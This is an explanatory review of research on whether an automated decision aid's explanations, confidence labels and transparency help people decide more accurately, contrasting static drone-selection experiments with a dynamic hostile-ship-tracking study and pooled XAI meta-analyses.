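# When explanations from an automated decision aid help people in dynamic tasks, and when they do not

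## What does a decision aid explain, and what makes a task dynamic?

An automated decision aid is software that recommends a diagnosis or an action while a person makes the final decision. Doctors, pilots, naval officers and drivers with navigation apps all use such aids. Almost no aid is right every time, so users have to work out when to follow it. Designers often try to help by having the aid give reasons for its recommendations.

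Most of the evidence that explanations help people comes from tasks in which each decision stands alone. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, for example, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people used automation more accurately when it disclosed more about itself. But in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) gave people reasons while they tracked moving ships, and accuracy did not improve. They suggested that the load of a task in which evidence builds up over time may leave people little capacity to use an explanation.

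### An aid that is sometimes wrong

Suppose a navigation app recommends that a driver leave the motorway at the next exit. The app has traffic data that the driver lacks, but the driver can see things missing from that data, such as a queue on the exit ramp. Over a year, the app recommends 100 detours, of which 80 are quicker. Its reliability, the share of its recommendations that are correct, is 80%. The driver takes 70 of the detours, so compliance, the share of recommendations that the person follows, is 70%.

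Compliance alone does not show whether the driver chose well. Suppose the driver took 60 of the 80 good detours and 10 of the 20 bad ones. Taking the 10 bad detours is misuse, which means following wrong advice. Turning down 20 good ones is disuse, which means rejecting correct advice. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used the terms more broadly, with misuse meaning overreliance on any kind of automation and disuse meaning its neglect, which they commonly traced to false alarms. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) applied both terms specifically to automated aids in *A Framework of Automation Use*. Neither misuse nor disuse has to be a lapse of judgment. A driver who knows nothing about the traffic does best to take every detour, even though 20 of them will be misuse.

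Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review of research on why people rely on machines, gives examples of both errors. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of their Airbus A320 failed to take manual control as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course and ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

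Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Compliance, by contrast, is behaviour. An operator may trust a system but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because using it takes more effort than it saves. So a higher trust rating after an explanation does not show that people now use the aid better. The important measure is calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the aid can do. Lee and See add a finer measure, resolution, which is how sharply a person's trust distinguishes a good system from a poor one. A driver who trusts a 60% accurate app about as much as a 95% accurate one has poor resolution, whatever their average level of trust.

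Trust also changes with experience. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, describe a programmer who at first accepts an AI assistant's suggestions in order to work quickly, starts checking them after some wrong outputs, and relaxes again once the assistant proves reliable. Earlier outcomes change how the programmer treats the next suggestion, even if its quality is the same.

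### Why the team usually falls between two benchmarks

Team performance is how well the person and the aid do together, and it should be compared with how well each does alone. In the example, the driver ends up on the quicker route in 70 of 100 trips, by taking 60 good detours and refusing 10 bad ones. If the same driver would have managed 55 without the app, using it adds 15 trips on the quicker route. But always following the app would have given 80, which is 10 more than the driver and the app achieved together.

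The general finding, according to Patton and colleagues, is that people working with an aid typically perform somewhere between people alone and the aid alone. When the task is hard for people and the aid is very reliable, their performance moves closer to the aid's but usually doesn't reach it. In the ship-tracking study, people got 75% right with an aid that was right 87% of the time. Unaided people in earlier studies had got about 50% right on the task.

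Some arithmetic shows why beating the aid is so difficult. Take a choice between two options, and let *R* be the aid's reliability, *g* the share of good recommendations that the person follows, and *b* the share of bad ones. Then

team accuracy = *R* × *g* + (1 − *R*) × (1 − *b*).

This exceeds *R* only if (1 − *R*)(1 − *b*) is greater than *R*(1 − *g*), which means the person must reject more bad recommendations than good ones. If the aid is right 80% of the time, good recommendations outnumber bad ones four to one, so the person must be more than four times as likely to reject a bad one as a good one. If it is right 95% of the time, they must be more than nineteen times as likely. The driver in the example rejects half of the bad detours and a quarter of the good ones, a ratio of only two. With more than two options, the required ratio is even higher, because someone who rejects a wrong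 recommendation may still choose another wrong option.

An explanation could therefore improve a team in two ways. It might persuade people to follow the aid more often, which raises both *g* and *b* and can at most bring the team up to the aid's level. Or it might help them tell good recommendations from bad, which is the only way to make the team better than the aid. Chen and colleagues are sceptical that explanations do the second reliably. They use the word complementarity for a team that does better than either member would alone, and they define it at each step of an interaction, given everything that has happened so far. They note that earlier work tested it only for a single step.

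### What an aid can show its user

Transparency is any information given to the user about what the aid is doing, why, or how sure it is. Engineers also use the word in nearly the opposite sense. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) distinguishes "seeing-through" transparency, where a remote-controlled robot responds so smoothly that the operator forgets the machine is there, from "seeing-into" transparency, where the display is designed to show how the machine works. Research on explanations is about "seeing-into" transparency.

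A display can show an aid's plan, its reasons, its confidence and the outcomes it predicts. Strictly, only the reasons for a recommendation are an explanation. Confidence information is the aid's estimate of how likely its recommendation is to be right, and it can guide a user even without reasons.

Researchers often sort these kinds into levels using one of two schemes. One comes from a 2020 review by Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft. As Patton and colleagues summarise it, low transparency gives basic information such as the system's intent or plan, medium transparency adds the reasoning behind the advice, and high transparency adds an estimate of confidence. The other is the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), its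 first level covers the agent's current state, goals and plans. The second covers the agent's reasoning and the constraints it considers. The third covers its projections of what will happen, the chance of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those projections.

| Kind of information | What a navigation app might show | Level in the 2020 review | SAT level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Leave at the next exit | Low | 1 |
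| Reasons | Accident ahead, two lanes closed | Medium | 2 |
| Confidence | 70% likely to be the quicker route | High | 3 |
| Predicted outcome | Arrival at 18:10 instead of 18:25 | Not listed separately | 3 |

Studies use these labels less consistently than the table suggests. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) compared five studies and found that "high" transparency meant predicted outcomes in some, uncertainty in another and extra reasoning in another. In one study, people guided a convoy with the help of a route-planning agent, whose low-transparency message was "Change to convoy path recommended." The medium version added that there was dense fog in the area, and the high version added how old the report was. The report's age is not a statement of confidence, and the experimenters thought it made the message more ambiguous. Higher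 levels also typically include everything from the lower ones, so if performance drops from medium to high, the cause could be either the kind of information added or the greater amount of it.

The SAT model takes its three levels from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Bhaskara illustrates it with a fighter pilot who sees three enemy aircraft, understands from their spacing and position what they are trying to do, and projects how likely they are to attack. Each stage in Endsley's theory builds on the one before, but the levels of the SAT model are independent, so a display can skip one. The model's creators expected that some displays should. Bhaskara notes that they thought an operator in a time-sensitive situation may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome, without the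 level that gives the reasons.

Transparency could raise or lower workload, the mental effort that a task demands. (Researchers measure workload with ratings, performance, or bodily signs such as pupil size.) More information on the screen gives users more to read and think about, but users who cannot see what an aid is doing must spend effort inferring it. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe both possibilities and suggest that the net effect may depend on the display's design as well as how much information it shows.

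Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, distinguishes disclosing something, which makes it available, from explaining it, which clarifies how it connects with other things. A rescue robot that sends the message "We should search through the kitchen" has disclosed a decision. If it adds that its sensors show two trapped people there, it has explained the decision. With disclosure alone, the human partner has to guess the connection, and different people may guess differently. If the robot says only that it plans to save children first, a partner might conclude that the building holds many children, when the robot is applying a rule that children are the most vulnerable. According to Verhagen, explanation reduces the effort of understanding because the partner no longer has to guess. Verhagen uses "transparency" only for disclosure, while most experimenters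 use it for both.

That saving has a price, since someone has to read the extra clause. When nothing else is going on, the price is small.

### What the word "dynamic" runs together

In a static task, a person makes one decision from a fixed set of evidence, and that decision does not affect later ones. An example is a radiologist reading a single scan on which software has marked a suspicious spot. In a dynamic task, the situation changes while the person is deciding, so they must revise their judgment as evidence arrives.

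The psychologist Ward Edwards gave the classic account of dynamic decisions in 1962: a person makes a series of decisions that depend on one another, in an environment that changes both by itself and because of what the person does. Later researchers added that the person must decide in real time, when the situation requires it and not when they feel ready. More recent researchers treat these features as matters of degree. Even a task with two options and no time limit can be dynamic if one choice changes the situation for later ones. Such a task is harder to learn when there is a delay between an action and its effect.

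Patton and colleagues instead emphasize the accumulation of evidence. People receive several batches of data, form a provisional judgment after each and revise it when the next one comes. Often they must also decide whether to stop or keep collecting. A doctor who treats a patient based on a first diagnosis learns from the patient's response whether the diagnosis was right. Unlike one-off decisions, these tasks require people to remember earlier states to interpret the present one, which draws on working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are currently thinking about.

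These two accounts do not pick out quite the same tasks. A weather forecaster revises a forecast all day as measurements come in but cannot alter the weather, which makes the job thoroughly dynamic in terms of evidence and only partly so on Edwards's account. It is more useful to separate four features that a "dynamic" task may have:

- Evidence arrives over time.
- The person's own actions change the evidence.
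- There is a deadline.
- Other tasks compete for the person's attention.

A task can have one of these features without the others. Jurors in a long trial revise their opinions as they hear evidence over many days, but they do not control the testimony, have no deadline, and have nothing else to do in the courtroom. A baggage screener with ten seconds for each bag has a deadline but little else, because the X-ray image stays the same and passing one bag does not change the next. The driver with the navigation app has all four. Traffic reports keep coming, leaving the motorway changes what the driver can see, the exit is approaching, and the car still needs steering.

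The ship-tracking result led to the hypothesis that explanations help less in dynamic tasks than in static ones. The benefit of explanations is the difference in performance between people who have an aid with explanations and people who have the same aid without them. Even if this benefit is smaller in dynamic tasks, the aid itself could still be useful. A single dynamic experiment that finds no benefit from explanations cannot establish the hypothesis, because the same explanation might also have failed in a static version of the task.

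Each of the four features could reduce the benefit of explanations in a different way. If evidence arrives over time, an explanation goes out of date, and the user has to read it again while trying to remember what came before. This feature could just as well increase the benefit, since a message that sums up the past evidence would spare the user's memory. If people's own actions change the evidence, they can test a recommendation by acting and watching what happens, so they may have little left to learn from the explanation. When there is a deadline, time spent reading leaves less time for the task. Competing tasks may mean that nobody reads the explanation at all.

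The routes need different remedies. A shorter message would help the driver who has four seconds before the exit, but not one who can already see the brake lights ahead.

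## How much do explanations help when each decision stands alone?

Psychologists at the University of Western Australia have produced much of the evidence that explanations help. In their experiments, people choose between uninhabited vehicles (drones that travel by land, water or air) with advice from an aid called the Recommender, and the researchers vary how much people can see of its workings. The task is static because the screen shows everything about a mission from the start and a bad choice does not affect the next mission. Most versions have a loose time limit. Later versions tighten the deadline, add extra tasks, or let people choose how much the display shows.

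### One mission with the Recommender

On each mission, the participant sees a map with a search area and two vehicles. Each vehicle has three numbers: how long it will take to arrive, how easily others could detect it, and how much fuel it will use. Lower is better for all three. A separate window shows the importance of each number as a percentage. The map also has four symbols for conditions such as rain or a thunderstorm. Only a symbol on a vehicle's path affects that vehicle, changing one of its numbers by a stated amount. The Recommender uses the same numbers, conditions and percentages to compare the vehicles, then labels the one it recommends Plan A and the other Plan B. The participant then picks one.

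Suppose arrival time counts for 80% of the decision. The aerial vehicle would normally take 20 minutes and the ground vehicle 28. A thunderstorm on the aerial vehicle's path adds 14 minutes, so the ground vehicle is the better choice. If the Recommender leaves out the storm, it will wrongly offer the aerial vehicle as Plan A. All its errors come from missing a relevant condition or miscalculating the effect of one.

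*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes an experiment with displays that would present this mistake very differently. The low-transparency display has only a table, with taller rows for the more important numbers, so the participant would have to work out the arrival times from the map to catch the error. The high-transparency display adds which vehicle the Recommender rates as better on each number, and bar graphs of the scores. Above each bar, a symbol marks each condition the Recommender included, with the amount it added or subtracted. The aerial vehicle's bar would show 20 with no storm symbol above it, while the map shows a storm on its path.

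Unlike most explanations, this one can therefore be checked item by item. The display also does some of the user's arithmetic and, in terms of the SAT model, adds both reasons and predicted outcomes at the same time. Any of these features could produce a benefit.

### More agreement or better judgment?

Tatasciore and colleagues had 131 students each complete 200 missions, half with each display. The Recommender was right 75% of the time, and after every mission the students learned whether its recommendation and their own decision had been correct. With high transparency, they followed 91% of its good recommendations, compared with 86% with low transparency, and rejected 73% of its bad ones, compared with 72%. They also made correct decisions faster, in 10.7 seconds on average instead of 11.7, and rated their workload slightly lower and their trust slightly higher.

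It would be easy to conclude from these figures that the explanation only made students agree more. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, can test that. It assumes that each recommendation gives the person an impression of how good it is, and that the person follows it if the impression is above some threshold. Good recommendations give better impressions on average, but the impressions from good and bad ones overlap. Discrimination, written *d*′, is the distance between the two averages. Bias, written *c*, describes where the threshold lies, and a negative value means that the person leans towards agreeing. With *g* and *b* again standing for the shares of good and bad recommendations that a person follows,

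*d*′ = *z*(*g*) − *z*(*b*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*g*) + *z*(*b*)],

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. An explanation could change either measure. The last two rows of the table apply these formulas to the students' averages, to show what each change would have done without the other.

| | Good recommendations followed | Bad recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Low transparency, measured | 86% | 72% |
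| High transparency, measured | 91% | 73% |
| Expected if students only agreed more | 91% | 63% |
| Expected if students only discriminated better | 89% | 77% |

The measured result lies between the two expected ones. With the explanation, students were better at telling good recommendations from bad ones (*d*′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15) and also leaned more towards agreeing (*c* went from −0.25 to −0.39), according to measures that Tatasciore and colleagues calculated for each student. Both changes led students to follow more good recommendations, but their effects on bad ones cancelled out.

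A bias towards agreeing can improve decisions. When an aid is right three times out of four and all errors are equally bad, a person with a *d*′ of about 2 gets the most missions right with a *c* of about −0.5. By that standard, the students still agreed too little. But if following bad advice is much worse than refusing good advice, as it may be in a military operation, the explanation did too little to prevent the more serious error, because students who had it still followed more than a quarter of the bad recommendations.

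Overall accuracy rose from about 82.5% to 86.5%, calculated with the formula for team accuracy. Both figures are well above the aid's own 75%, which is unusual for a person working with an aid. The students were already good at the task, getting about 83% right in 20 practice missions without the Recommender. Because practice came first, it is not a fair baseline, but it suggests that the aid added almost nothing when it gave little explanation, and that the gain came with the explanation.

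### Why the confidence labels did not help

For each mission, about half of the students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers had told them that these labels meant 90% and 60%, which was accurate. Students who saw the labels did no better overall than those who did not.

The confidence labels changed how readily students agreed with the Recommender, but students told good recommendations from bad about as well with either label. When the label showed high confidence, they followed 91% of good recommendations and rejected 64% of bad ones. When it showed only some confidence, the figures were 87% and 74%. Tatasciore and colleagues had thought that low confidence might prompt students to study the explanation more closely. In that case the label should have helped more with the high-transparency display, but it did not.

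One reason may be that students had little to gain from the labels. Even when a recommendation has only a 60% chance of being right, it is a better choice than the alternative for someone who knows nothing else about the mission. On high-confidence missions, students were right about 88% of the time, and always agreeing would have raised that only to 90%. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots made decisions about ice on their aircraft. Low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do better by always rejecting it, and some reported doing so. Confidence information made those pilots less likely to follow wrong advice, but they also rejected low-confidence advice that was correct.

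Other experiments are consistent with the vehicle result. Bartlett and McCarley asked people whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, and found no benefit from showing the aid's certainty as a rating, odds or a percentage. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) also found no benefit in a ship-collision task.

### The aid's reliability and the need for a recommendation

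Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested whether an explanation helps people more when the aid is poor or when it is good. They gave 193 people a Recommender that was either 65% or 90% reliable, without telling them the exact figure. The less transparent display showed each vehicle's final score, and the more transparent one also showed the conditions and adjustments behind it. The difference between the displays is therefore closer to a pure explanation than in the experiment with 131 students.

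This time the explanation made correct decisions much faster, at 13.5 seconds compared with 18.0 without it. People also handled 94% of the good recommendations correctly with the explanation, compared with 88% without it. Without the explanation, they did worse on good recommendations when the aid was less reliable, but the explanation closed that gap. Gegoff and colleagues concluded that the explanation had removed the extra disuse that comes with an unreliable aid.

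That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the study measured. Participants had to choose a vehicle and also state whether the Recommender's information was accurate, since it could make a small error and still recommend the right vehicle. Their response to a good recommendation counted as correct only if both answers were right, so someone who followed good advice but overlooked a harmless error was marked wrong. Some of the gap that closed may therefore have come from participants overlooking errors rather than rejecting good advice.

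The explanation did not reduce misuse. People using the more reliable aid rejected 65% of its bad recommendations with the explanation and 67% without it. People who had the explanation with the less reliable aid rejected 76%. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people check an aid less closely when it is nearly always right, so they miss its rare errors even when the explanation shows them. The experiment did not track where people looked, so it cannot show whether they skipped the explanation or read it and did not understand it. The figures for the more reliable aid are also imprecise, because each person saw at most 12 bad recommendations in 120 missions.

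*Deciphering Automation Transparency* describes a 2025 experiment that tested whether the display helped mainly by doing people's arithmetic. If so, it should also have helped without a recommendation. People chose vehicles with no extra information, a medium amount or a lot, both with and without recommendations. Extra information made decisions faster and reduced workload, but it improved accuracy significantly only when there was also a recommendation.

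So the benefit to accuracy is related to how people handle advice. They may use the extra information to check the recommendation, or the information may just make the recommendation more convincing, which raises accuracy if the aid is usually right. Two other results from the experiment favour the second possibility. People examined the extra information more closely when they had no recommendation, and recommendations made them worse at judging whether the system's information was accurate.

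The basic result has held up in further experiments with the task. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), higher transparency again improved accuracy, speed, workload and trust. Some participants also received feedback when their trust was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display carefully, but it did not make them more accurate. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that transparency improved accuracy only for people with better attention control, the ability to keep one's attention where it is needed. So even in static tasks, transparency can help on average while some users get no benefit.

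### Experiments in which accuracy did not improve

Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) used a similar vehicle task in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*. Participants could check the aid's advice with a calculator, but lost money each time they did. The experimenters also varied how much money depended on each decision. When more was at stake, participants checked more often and rejected more of the bad recommendations.

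Greater transparency did not make decisions more accurate, but it made people use the calculator less and removed the extra time they otherwise spent on high-stakes decisions. They seem to have treated the explanation as a substitute for checking. This saves time and effort if accuracy stays the same, but it is risky because the aid's explanation can contain the aid's own mistakes, which a separate calculation might avoid.

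According to Tatasciore and colleagues, greater transparency made people more inclined to agree with the aid's advice and worse at telling good advice from bad in a 2021 study led by Adella Bhaskara, in which people managed several unmanned vehicles. They suggest that people may not always process the extra information well enough to check the advice.

Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024) ran the largest experiment in which transparency made decisions worse (*Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*). The 645 participants, recruited online and without medical training, looked for a tumour in each of 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained one. For most participants, software drew a red box around suspicious areas. It correctly marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the tumours, depending on the group, and half of these groups were told the figure in advance.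 Another group worked without software.

Knowing the software's figure did not change how many tumours people missed. When the figure was 33% or 67%, knowing it made people report more tumours that were not there. Across all the groups, it also made them worse at telling whether a tumour was present. In a clinic, the extra false reports would mean calling more healthy women back for tests.

Kunar and colleagues' main explanation is that transparency made people trust the software too much. The figure was easy to misunderstand, because it gave the share of tumours that the software marked, and people might take it for the chance that a red box was right. The software with the 83% figure correctly marked 10 tumours, but it also drew boxes on 47 of the 188 healthy images and one in the wrong place on an image with a tumour. Only 10 of its 58 boxes, or 17%, were correct.

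But if excessive trust were the cause, false alarms should have increased most with the 83% software, and they did not increase at all with it. Kunar and colleagues also consider the opposite explanation, that people who heard a low figure stopped using the software. A comparison with the group that had no software fits this explanation better. People who knew the figure raised about as many false alarms as that group, while those who used the 33% software without knowing the figure raised fewer. The software left three quarters of the healthy images unmarked, so people who relied on it may have been less inclined to see tumours in them.

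On either account, the experiment is weak evidence about explanations, because participants received one number before they started and no reasons for any particular box. Information about accuracy does not always do harm, either. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people searched images more thoroughly after hearing that the software was less accurate.

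### What the pooled studies show

Reviews of automation research generally find that transparency helps. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, Sargent, Walters and Wickens's *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (2023), and two narrative reviews to support the conclusion that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without adding time or effort. One of the narrative reviews, by van de Merwe and colleagues, examined 17 experiments. In six, people responded to an aid's proposals, as in the vehicle task, and in the rest they supervised or only monitored a system.

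Three of the 17 experiments found that people judged proposals more accurately when the system was more transparent. Results for speed were mixed, and only two experiments found an increase in workload. Van de Merwe and colleagues call the effect of transparency promising for people who respond to proposals or supervise a system. But they sorted results into improvements, declines and no effect without combining them into one estimate, and the studies had between 10 and 176 participants. Twelve experiments used people who were not experts in the job.

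Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* is less favourable. It statistically combined ten studies and did not show that transparency improves task performance on average in studies of this kind. A modest benefit may still exist, but it would be hard to confirm with only ten studies whose tasks and definitions of transparency varied.

Studies of explanations from machine-learning systems have had far more participants. The most thorough analysis of one-off decisions is Haag's (2026) *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* ("XAI" stands for explainable AI), which covers 33 studies in which people chose between options with the help of an AI system. Some explanations showed which features of a case had influenced the prediction. Others presented similar cases, or the change that would have led to a different prediction.

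Haag reports effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. People who had AI predictions with explanations did much better than people with no help (*g* = 0.52), but most of that gain could come from the predictions. People who had both did only slightly better than people who had the predictions alone (*g* = 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a normal curve, a random person with both would outscore a random person with only predictions about 52.5% of the time.

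Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based on factors such as how the researchers assigned people to groups and whether they excluded participants afterwards. The benefit was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05 and not statistically significant in those with a low risk. No type of explanation did reliably better than the others.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier and broader analysis, also found little sign of a benefit from explanations. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence information made a significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers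 should pay less attention to both. Their result is weaker evidence than Haag's, which compared people with and without explanations in the same study. Vaccaro and colleagues compared results across very different tasks and groups of people, so a small benefit could easily go undetected.

### When an explanation adds something

These averages combine tasks in which explanations help with tasks in which they do little. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-examines two earlier studies. All three kinds of explanation improved people's accuracy at spotting deceptive text in one study, but explanations did little in the other, where people judged whether a text was positive or negative. The re-analysis attributes the difference to how much new information the explanations gave people. Most readers can already tell an angry review from a happy one, so highlighting the angry words gives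 them nothing new. Deception is much harder to spot. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, unaided people were right only 51.1% of the time, barely better than guessing.

Even experts do not always benefit from explanations. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) includes data from expert dermatologists who were no more accurate when an AI system explained its advice than when it gave the advice alone. A method that combined the doctors' judgments with the AI's independent ones raised accuracy by three percentage points.

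Making an explanation more convincing does not help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar among people who received neutral explanations, and lower among those who received explanations designed to be either extremely persuasive or not very persuasive. This fits the arithmetic of team accuracy, since a persuasive explanation can make the aid's mistakes look right.

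### How strong is the evidence for static tasks?

In the vehicle experiments, explanations usually helped people with static tasks, if faster decisions count as help. The evidence that they improved accuracy is weaker. Several experiments found a moderate benefit, but most of these came from one research group and used students as participants, and the explanations rarely helped people reject bad advice. Across AI-supported decisions in general, the average benefit of explanations to accuracy is close to zero.

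If the usual benefit in a static task is Haag's 0.09 standard deviations, an experiment comparing people with and without explanations would need about 1,900 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 50 people per group, it would miss the benefit more than nine times out of ten. It would therefore be unsurprising if a dynamic experiment of that size found no benefit, even if dynamic tasks were no different from static ones. In the vehicle task, the improvement in discrimination was larger, between 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations. If the usual benefit were that large, a null result in a dynamic task would be stronger evidence that dynamic tasks differ from static ones, although a reliable test would still need more than 100 people per group.

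The vehicle and ship-tracking tasks differ in more than whether the situation changes. Students practising the vehicle task alone did better than the aid, whereas the ship-tracking aid was far better than unaided people. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54).

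Vaccaro and colleagues describe a case in which the same researchers used AI systems with the same accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. People who could identify birds 81% of the time on their own reached 90% with the AI's help. People who could spot fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, explanations may help in the vehicle task because students know enough to check the Recommender's working, and may fail in ship tracking because people cannot judge the advice well even when it comes with reasons.

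## What happened when an explanation was added to a ship-tracking task?

People in the hostile-ship experiment had to obtain the evidence themselves, one move at a time, whereas students in the vehicle task could see it all at once. Patton and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of an automated aid in a dynamic decision task, from 1987, and of none that had added explanations. They predicted that people would be more accurate if they were given the aid's reasons.

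### One trial

The screen shows the player's own ship as a yellow cross and six other ships as numbered green circles. The player clicks an arrow to move up, down, left or right, and the other ships all move at the same time. One of the six is hostile. It either hunts, taking whichever move brings it closest to the player, or shadows, copying the player's moves so that the distance between them stays about the same. Three of the harmless ships head for fixed points that the player cannot see, and the other two patrol in rectangles around the centre of the screen. The player has to identify the hostile ship and say whether it is hunting or shadowing, so a random guess would be right one time in twelve.

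Players learn little from a single move, because each ship follows its plan on only about 75% of moves and otherwise goes in a random direction, as a real ship might because of wind, tides or other business. Suppose the player moves left, and ships 2 and 5 also move left. Ship 2 might be shadowing the player, while ship 5 might be on the leftward leg of its patrol. If the player then moves up, a shadowing ship will probably go up too, and a patrolling ship will probably continue left. The player would learn much less by moving left again. Players also have to remember how each ship responded to earlier moves.

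Players make 5 to 35 moves before ending the trial and answering. They then learn whether they were right, but not what they got wrong.

After each move, the aid counts how often each ship has moved as a hunting ship would, and how often as a shadowing ship would. It then turns the ship with the highest count yellow, choosing at random if there is a tie. The highlight does not appear until the sixth move because early counts are unreliable. With five harmless ships and two kinds of hostile behaviour to check, a coincidence can look like hostility in ten ways. In simulations, the aid's reliability levelled off at 94% after about 24 moves, so a player who stops early gets worse advice. A player who happens to move in step with a patrolling ship also gets worse advice.

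Half of the participants also saw a line of text below the ships, and this text changed as the counts did. In Patton and colleagues' example, the text names one ship and includes how often it has shadowed the player ("13 out of the last 15 moves"). Everyone saw the yellow highlight, so any difference between the groups should come from the added text.

The sentence adds the ship's behaviour and a count to the highlight. The behaviour is half of the answer the player has to give, and the count shows how strong the evidence is. Patton and colleagues classify the message as reasoning, but 13 out of 15 is more convincing than 8 out of 15, so it also works a little like confidence information. Because the message sums up the past moves, the player has less to remember. If reducing the load on memory makes explanations more useful in dynamic tasks, this message had a good chance of showing that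 effect.

### The three blocks

Patton and colleagues recruited 128 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They excluded two who made few moves and scored below chance. The other 126 completed 3 practice trials, 8 trials without the aid, 16 with it, and 2 more without it, in about 45 minutes. The researchers randomly chose who would see explanations during the 16 aided trials. They told everyone that each trial contained a hostile ship and that the aid became more accurate with more moves.

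People did better in the second block than in the first, but practice is unlikely to explain this improvement with the aid. Accuracy in the last two trials, which were included to check for an effect of practice, was lower than in the first eight. This drop is also evidence against Patton and colleagues' hope that watching the highlighted ship would teach people to recognise hostile behaviour for themselves.

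### How much the aid helped

With the aid, people answered correctly 75% of the time, roughly 25 percentage points more than without it. They also needed an average of 15.9 moves instead of 20.0. The 25 points may slightly overstate the benefit, since the first eight trials were also people's introduction to the task. In *How history trails and set size influence detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2022), people got 57% right over 18 unaided trials of nearly the same task.

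At 75% correct, people were still 12 points short of the aid's own 87%, but the two figures measure slightly different things. Patton and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if both the ship and the behaviour were right, whereas the highlight only picks out a ship. People who chose the right ship named the right behaviour 93% of the time, so they must have found the right ship in about 81% of trials, only 6 points short of the aid.

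The compliance figures fit this interpretation. People followed 87% of all recommendations and 71% of the wrong ones, which means they followed about 89% of the correct ones. Following those correct recommendations would alone have led them to the right ship in about 78% of trials.

Patton and colleagues argue that people were not following the aid blindly, because they followed wrong advice less often (71%) than the aid was right (87%). It is more direct to compare that 71% with the 89% of correct advice that they followed. People were about 2.7 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a correct one, which shows some judgment. But to do better than an aid with 87% reliability, they would have needed a ratio of at least 6.7, by the formula for team accuracy. One difficulty is that the person and the aid rely on the same moves. If the player's route happens to match a patrol, the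 patrolling ship will look hostile to both.

The aid also helped in a harder version of the task. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) used between 5 and 20 other ships and a less reliable aid. Accuracy was 26% without the aid and 43% with it. The experiment did not include explanations, so it shows only that an aid can be useful in a demanding dynamic task.

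### What changed when people could read the reasons

The table compares the people who saw explanations with those who saw only the highlight. The *p* value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if explanations had no effect.

| Measure | Highlight only | Highlight and explanation | Difference in standard deviations | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with the aid | – | – | 0.13 | 0.45 |
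| Trust in the aid, from 1 to 7 | 5.03 | 5.49 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| All recommendations followed | 86% | 88% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 68% | 74% | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Moves per trial | 15.1 | 16.5 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Correct answers after losing the aid | 39% | 50% | – | 0.11 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups with and without the explanation. Although the explanation stated the ship's behaviour, people who chose the right ship named its behaviour correctly about equally often with it (93.5%) and without it (92.9%). Even if all of them had named the behaviour correctly, accuracy would have risen by only about 6 points.

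Trust was the only measure in the table that differed significantly. People rated it with a single question at the end, after the two trials without the aid. With six comparisons, there is about a one in six chance that at least one would reach *p* = 0.03 by luck. The increase is still plausible, because higher trust is a common result in this research. What people did, however, did not clearly change, which fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance.

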